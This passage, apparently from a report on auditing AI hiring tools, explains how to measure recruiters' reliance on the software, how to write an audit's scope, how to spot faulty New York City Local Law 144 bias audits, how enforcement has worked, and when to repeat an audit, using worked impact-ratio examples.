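| Contacts chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| Contacts found in searches after checking the list | 0.876 |

Auditing the program alone would have given a ratio of about 0.7, but women fared better among the people recruiters contacted. The tool-level result would therefore have overstated the disparity at the end of the stage.

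These results don't show that adding a recruiter always helps. Recruiters chose which lists to check, so the jobs whose lists they checked may have differed from the others. The ratios compare all the men and women with available CVs, whatever their qualifications, so the ratios also depend on which vacancies employers sent in. Combining every type of job hides wide variation. The average ratio among people contacted for electrician jobs, for example, was 0.59. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company doesn't know whom employers eventually hired.

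The three studies don't give auditors a single rate of reliance to apply everywhere. At Jobindex, recruiters could look beyond the recommended list, while participants in the University of Washington experiment had only four qualified people to choose from. An auditor needs evidence from the workplace where the employer uses the tool.

#### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is how often the recruiter agrees with the software, but a high rate of agreement can hide a problem. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Recruiters then make these choices:

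| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool and interviewed | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Rejected by the tool but interviewed anyway | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total interviewed | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Recruiters agree with the tool in 165 of 200 cases (82.5%), at similar rates for women (80%) and men (85%). But they reject more of the women the tool recommended and advance more of the men it rejected, so the impact ratio falls from 1.0 to about 0.73. The auditor should count each kind of override separately for each group, and read a sample of the applications to see whether qualifications explain the difference.

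### When to widen the audit

A wider audit isn't always better, since an auditor can learn whether a personality score changes with the file format without knowing an employer's hiring totals. But in four situations, examining only the tool is likely to leave an important question unanswered.

One time to examine the whole hiring process is when a person decides whom the tool will search for. At Barcelona Activa, the analyst's keywords and filters determined what TalentClue looked for. An auditor could run test searches to learn how the platform responds, but wouldn't learn which searches analysts usually make, so the audit should include the analysts' actual searches. If the employer didn't save them, the auditor could give the same vacancy to several analysts and compare the candidates they find.

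An auditor should also look beyond the tool when reviewers follow its output almost automatically. The tool's own figures may then predict the result well, but the employer can't fairly present the human review as a safeguard. The auditor can check by counting overrides and recording how long reviewers spend on each application. This evidence may also affect whether the tool falls under New York City's law or California's privacy rules. Adding only the human review step to the audit may be enough.

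If the vendor refuses to explain how its tool works, an auditor may still be able to study it from outside, provided the auditor can get an account and the contract allows testing. Rhea and colleagues studied Humantic AI and Crystal this way. Otherwise, the best remaining evidence may be the employer's records of who entered and left the hiring stage. Those records can reveal a disparity without showing whether the vendor's ranking caused it. *Applied and Filtered* recommends that public agencies require access to documentation, test results and operational data before they deploy a high-risk system.

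Finally, an auditor who wants to know whether the employer discriminates has to look beyond any single tool and include interviews, job offers and people who entered by another route, such as an employee's recommendation. Vecchione and colleagues note that researchers can't easily use fictitious applications to test jobs filled through social networks, but an auditor with the employer's records can at least count those hires. The auditor should report results for each stage as well as the total, because under *Teal* a fair overall result does not excuse an unfair barrier.

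### What a wider audit costs

An end-to-end audit needs far more access than a test of one product. The Barcelona audit had the agency's cooperation and five years of records, but still lacked the analysts' searches and TalentClue's ranking method. At Jobindex, only Kaya, a company employee, could use the dataset. An employer may be reluctant to give an outsider records of its managers' decisions, especially if rejected applicants could use the findings against it. The auditor may have to accept less independence to get better access.

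A result is also harder to explain when more people and programs contributed to it. Good records help. Jobindex logged which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, so Kaya and Bogers could see where the ratio changed. Even with these logs, they couldn't explain why recruiters who had checked the recommendations contacted a more balanced group in their later searches.

The results are also harder to compare. Another TalentClue customer with different analysts can't assume that its full-time ratio would be 0.758. Human decisions can also vary with workload. Jobindex told recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain some of the month-to-month changes in their ratios. An auditor who studied only one month could get an unrepresentative result.

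An auditor can limit these costs by mapping the whole process but testing only parts of it in depth. The map should show every tool and person that can advance or reject a candidate. The auditor then counts who enters and leaves each stage, by group and type of job, and investigates the stages with large gaps or missing records. In Barcelona, that would have meant starting with the shortlists for full-time jobs and asking the analysts to begin saving their keywords and filters.

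## Writing the scope of an audit and judging one

An auditor should write down the chosen tool, stage and set of applicants before calculating any results. Otherwise, the auditor or a paying client could try several versions of the audit and publish the most flattering one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of published New York City bias audits, calls this risk "discrimination-hacking".

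New York City's rules leave most of these choices open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, points out that the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires a published summary to give the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The department doesn't require the tool's version, hiring stage, position or pass mark, so readers of a complete summary might still not know what the auditor tested.

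### The fields of a scope statement

The table below lists the fields of a fuller scope statement. The last column fills them in for the resume ranker in the hotel chain's suite, with invented dates and applicant numbers.

| Field | Who supplies it | Entry for the resume ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Vendor | Resume parser 8.0, made by another company, and ranking model 5.2, audited together |
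| Stage | Employer | Screening, between the application and the chat interview |
| Purpose | Vendor for the intended use, employer for the actual use | Intended: score how well a resume matches the job description. Actual: reject weak matches |
| Settings and cut-off | Employer, with a dated copy of the settings | Reject below 60; parser on standard settings |
| Positions | Employer | Receptionist |
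| Employer | Employer | This hotel chain only; no data from the vendor's other customers |
| People assessed | Employer | All 1,200 applicants: 640 women, 480 men and 80 who did not state their sex |
| Dates | Employer for applications, vendor for updates | January 1 to June 30, 2026; no updates or new settings in that period |
| Tools before and after | Employer, with versions from the vendor | Before: outreach matcher 3.1. After: chat-interview scorer 2.4 and candidate summary 1.7, which receives the ranking score |
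| Who acts on the output | Employer | Software rejects applicants below 60; recruiters review the others |
| Exclusions and reasons | Auditor | Outreach matcher: a separate tool. Hiring manager's use of the score: needs its own evidence. Age and disability: no data. Job performance: too few hires so far |

The purpose field has two parts because an employer may use a score in a way the vendor never intended. If the vendor's manual says the score is for sorting applications, but the employer uses it to reject people, the auditor should report the difference.

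"All applicants" includes anyone whose resume the parser could not read, even though a list of scores would leave them out.

Exclusions need reasons because a reader will judge an exclusion differently depending on why it was made. The chain can't supply performance data for receptionists it hired last month, but it would have no such excuse for withholding the records of rejected applicants.

The vendor usually can't see whether recruiters read low-scoring applications, and the employer usually can't see whether the vendor has retrained the model, so the auditor should check what each says against the software's logs. Employers can make this easier when they buy the tool. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises them to sign contracts that require vendors to support audits and give notice of changes. In HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit.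 That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study that found disparities hidden in Pymetrics's pooled results, suggests adding a contract clause that requires the vendor to report selection rates for each position and demographic group.

A notice to applicants cannot replace a scope statement. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to tell applicants a tool's trade name and purpose, what personal data it analyzes and where the data come from. Washington Legal Foundation's list of these requirements does not include the tool's version or pass mark.

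### What the finished audit would support

Suppose the ranker passes 352 of the 640 women and 288 of the 480 men:

impact ratio for women = (352 / 640) ÷ (288 / 480) = 0.55 ÷ 0.60 = 0.92

The gap is about 1.7 standard deviations, so chance could explain it. The auditor also has to consider the 80 people who did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues suggest calculating how far the missing answers could move the result. The worst case for women is that all 80 were women and the ranker rejected every one of them:

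lowest possible ratio = (352 / 720) ÷ (288 / 480) = 0.49 ÷ 0.60 = 0.81

Filling in the missing answers therefore couldn't bring a ratio below 0.8 in this audit, but it could in many real audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they examined lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave the number of people with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that this case is unlikely, because it puts all of those people into the same group. When they instead assumed that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

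The hotel chain could fairly publish this conclusion: "From January to June 2026, ranking model 5.2, with parser 8.0 and a cut-off of 60, passed women who applied for receptionist jobs at 0.92 times the rate for men. Chance could explain the difference."

The chain could not conclude that its suite treats women fairly, because the outreach matcher may have invited very few of them. The audit didn't examine whether higher scores go with better work, so the chain could not tell a hiring manager that they do. The result would also provide no evidence about older applicants or people applying to be cooks.

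The vendor could show the audit to another hotel company, but only as an example of how the ranker performed for one customer.

### How to recognize a faulty scope

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every bias audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits by their count. They could not identify the position in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, it was also hard to compare one year's audit with the next, because a change in selection rates might have come from a change in the tool.

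#### One result for a whole suite

The hotel chain's "hiring assistant" has five functions. If the chain published a single selection rate for it, readers could not tell whether the "selected" people had been invited to apply, scored at least 60 or got a meeting with the hiring manager. Readers can test any audit report by checking whether it states what people were selected for. If it doesn't, the auditor has either combined several tools or failed to name the stage.

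#### Data from other employers or from no employer

The number of applicants can reveal a pooled audit. If the hotel chain had 1,200 applicants in the audit period and its report covered 90,000, nearly all the data came from somewhere else.

Identical results in different companies' reports are another clue. Gerchick and colleagues found such matches, which they call "silent duplicates". They thought it likely that reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington shared some underlying analyses. The city allows pooling, so a duplicate doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. But someone applying to JetBlue would want to know how much of the data came from JetBlue, and readers of these audits often couldn't find out.

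About 16% of the reports used test data instead of results from real applicants, and another 9% did not make clear which they used. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores couldn't show how the hiring tool treats anyone. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

#### Settings unlike those in use

The city's scoring rate, which counts people who score above the median, ignores the employer's cut-off. A reader can often recognize this rate from the totals, because about half of all applicants will be above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth should also publish a ratio for that tenth. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, which would also help employers that later change their cut-off.

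#### A tool left out because a person "makes the final decision"

The hotel chain might leave its chat-interview scorer out of an audit because recruiters decide who advances. To judge that exclusion, a reader needs to know what happens to applicants with low scores. Suppose the scorer flags 200 of 500 applicants as low-scoring, and recruiters advance 6 of those 200 (3%) and 240 of the other 300 (80%). The recruiters may have reached the same view independently, but the chain can't assume that, so the scorer belongs in the audit.

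#### Conclusions wider than the evidence

Some auditors drew conclusions that their data did not support. One published a dashboard that marked every result green, or "clear", using only test data. Another reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

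Readers can also check a report's arithmetic. An impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so it should not exceed 1. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. A ratio above 1 isn't necessarily a sign of bias, but readers should recalculate the results from the counts before comparing them with another audit's.

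### Employers that publish no audit

Readers can judge an audit's scope only if someone has published it. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports a search for Local Law 144 audits a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. They confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the use of a tool from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they confirmed audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

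It would be wrong to conclude that the other employers broke the law. Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the output. Outsiders can't see this, and the employer makes the judgment itself. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for the resulting situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They give seven possible explanations for one:

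- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends its notices to applicants privately.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt a tool from the law.

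The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent afterward. But the later search by Gerchick and colleagues, which took more than a year, found audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The published audits may also be unusually favorable. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), and Wright and colleagues report that some of them believed many or even most hiring tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that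 had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why.

An employer has reason to keep a poor audit result private, because it could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. By comparison, the fine for failing to comply is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. That share can be high even if low ratios are rare, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low figure to count. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit limited to sex would have missed them.

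### Enforcement in New York City

Employers faced little pressure to get their audit scopes right in the law's first two years. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She also said the agency had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

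Few complaints did not necessarily mean few violations. The agency asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. For a review published in December 2025, staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

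The Comptroller also repeated the agency's check of 32 companies that had published audits, and found at least 17 potential problems where the agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including those with silent duplicates.

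The 17 problems are unproven, but the difference between the two counts is large enough to cast doubt on the agency's reviews. DLA Piper notes that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The check also could not catch an employer that had wrongly decided it didn't need an audit, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits.

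To find those employers, the agency has to investigate without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it could. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

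The agency has since changed its leadership and its approach. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. By November, the agency had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

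This makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but it doesn't show that the agency has started checking scopes. Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and customer service, which could take up much of the new capacity. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use now. An employer that thinks the law doesn't cover a tool should still keep a scope statement for it, with evidence of how recruiters use the output, because the employer may have to defend that conclusion.

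### When to audit again

New York City's yearly deadline is useful, but it doesn't guarantee new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. A few of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

A tool can also change a week after its audit. The scope statement helps here, because a change to any of its fields is a reason to check whether the old result still applies. The amount of work depends on the change:

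| Change | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained ranking model | The whole audit |
| New parser version | Tests of the extracted fields, then the scores and selection rates |
| New cut-off | Selection rates at the new cut-off, and the evidence that justifies it |
| New position | Selection rates for its applicants, and evidence that the score is relevant to the job |
| New or altered earlier tool | Counts of who reaches the ranker, checks of any data it receives, and selection rates |
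| New person or program acting on the score | Checks of how people with high and low scores fare |

A new cut-off is the easiest change to check, because the employer can use stored scores before it alters anything. Suppose the hotel chain wants to raise its cut-off from 60 to 70. Among the applicants in the audit, 192 of the 640 women and 192 of the 480 men scored at least 70:

impact ratio for women = (192 / 640) ÷ (192 / 480) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

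The ratio would fall from 0.92 to 0.75, and the gap would be about 3.5 standard deviations. The chain would need a good reason to go ahead.

When a vendor changes its model, the employer can't assume the old audit results still apply. The vendor may describe the update as minor, but the employer can test that by running a saved set of applications through both versions. If many applicants cross the cut-off in either direction, the employer needs a new audit before it relies on the update. If hardly any do, the old results are still reasonable evidence for a while, although the saved set may contain too few unusual resumes to show every effect.

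A change to an earlier tool is easy to miss because the audited tool stays the same. If the chain set its outreach matcher to search within 60 miles instead of 30, different people would apply and the ranker's selection rates could change. The auditor would not need to repeat the tests of file formats and page layouts. But if the chain added a chatbot that rejected some applicants before they reached the ranker, the auditor would also have to count those applicants.

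The employer should keep the old report online when it publishes a new one. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that new audits often replaced old ones at the same web address. Someone rejected in March may need the audit that covered the version in use then.
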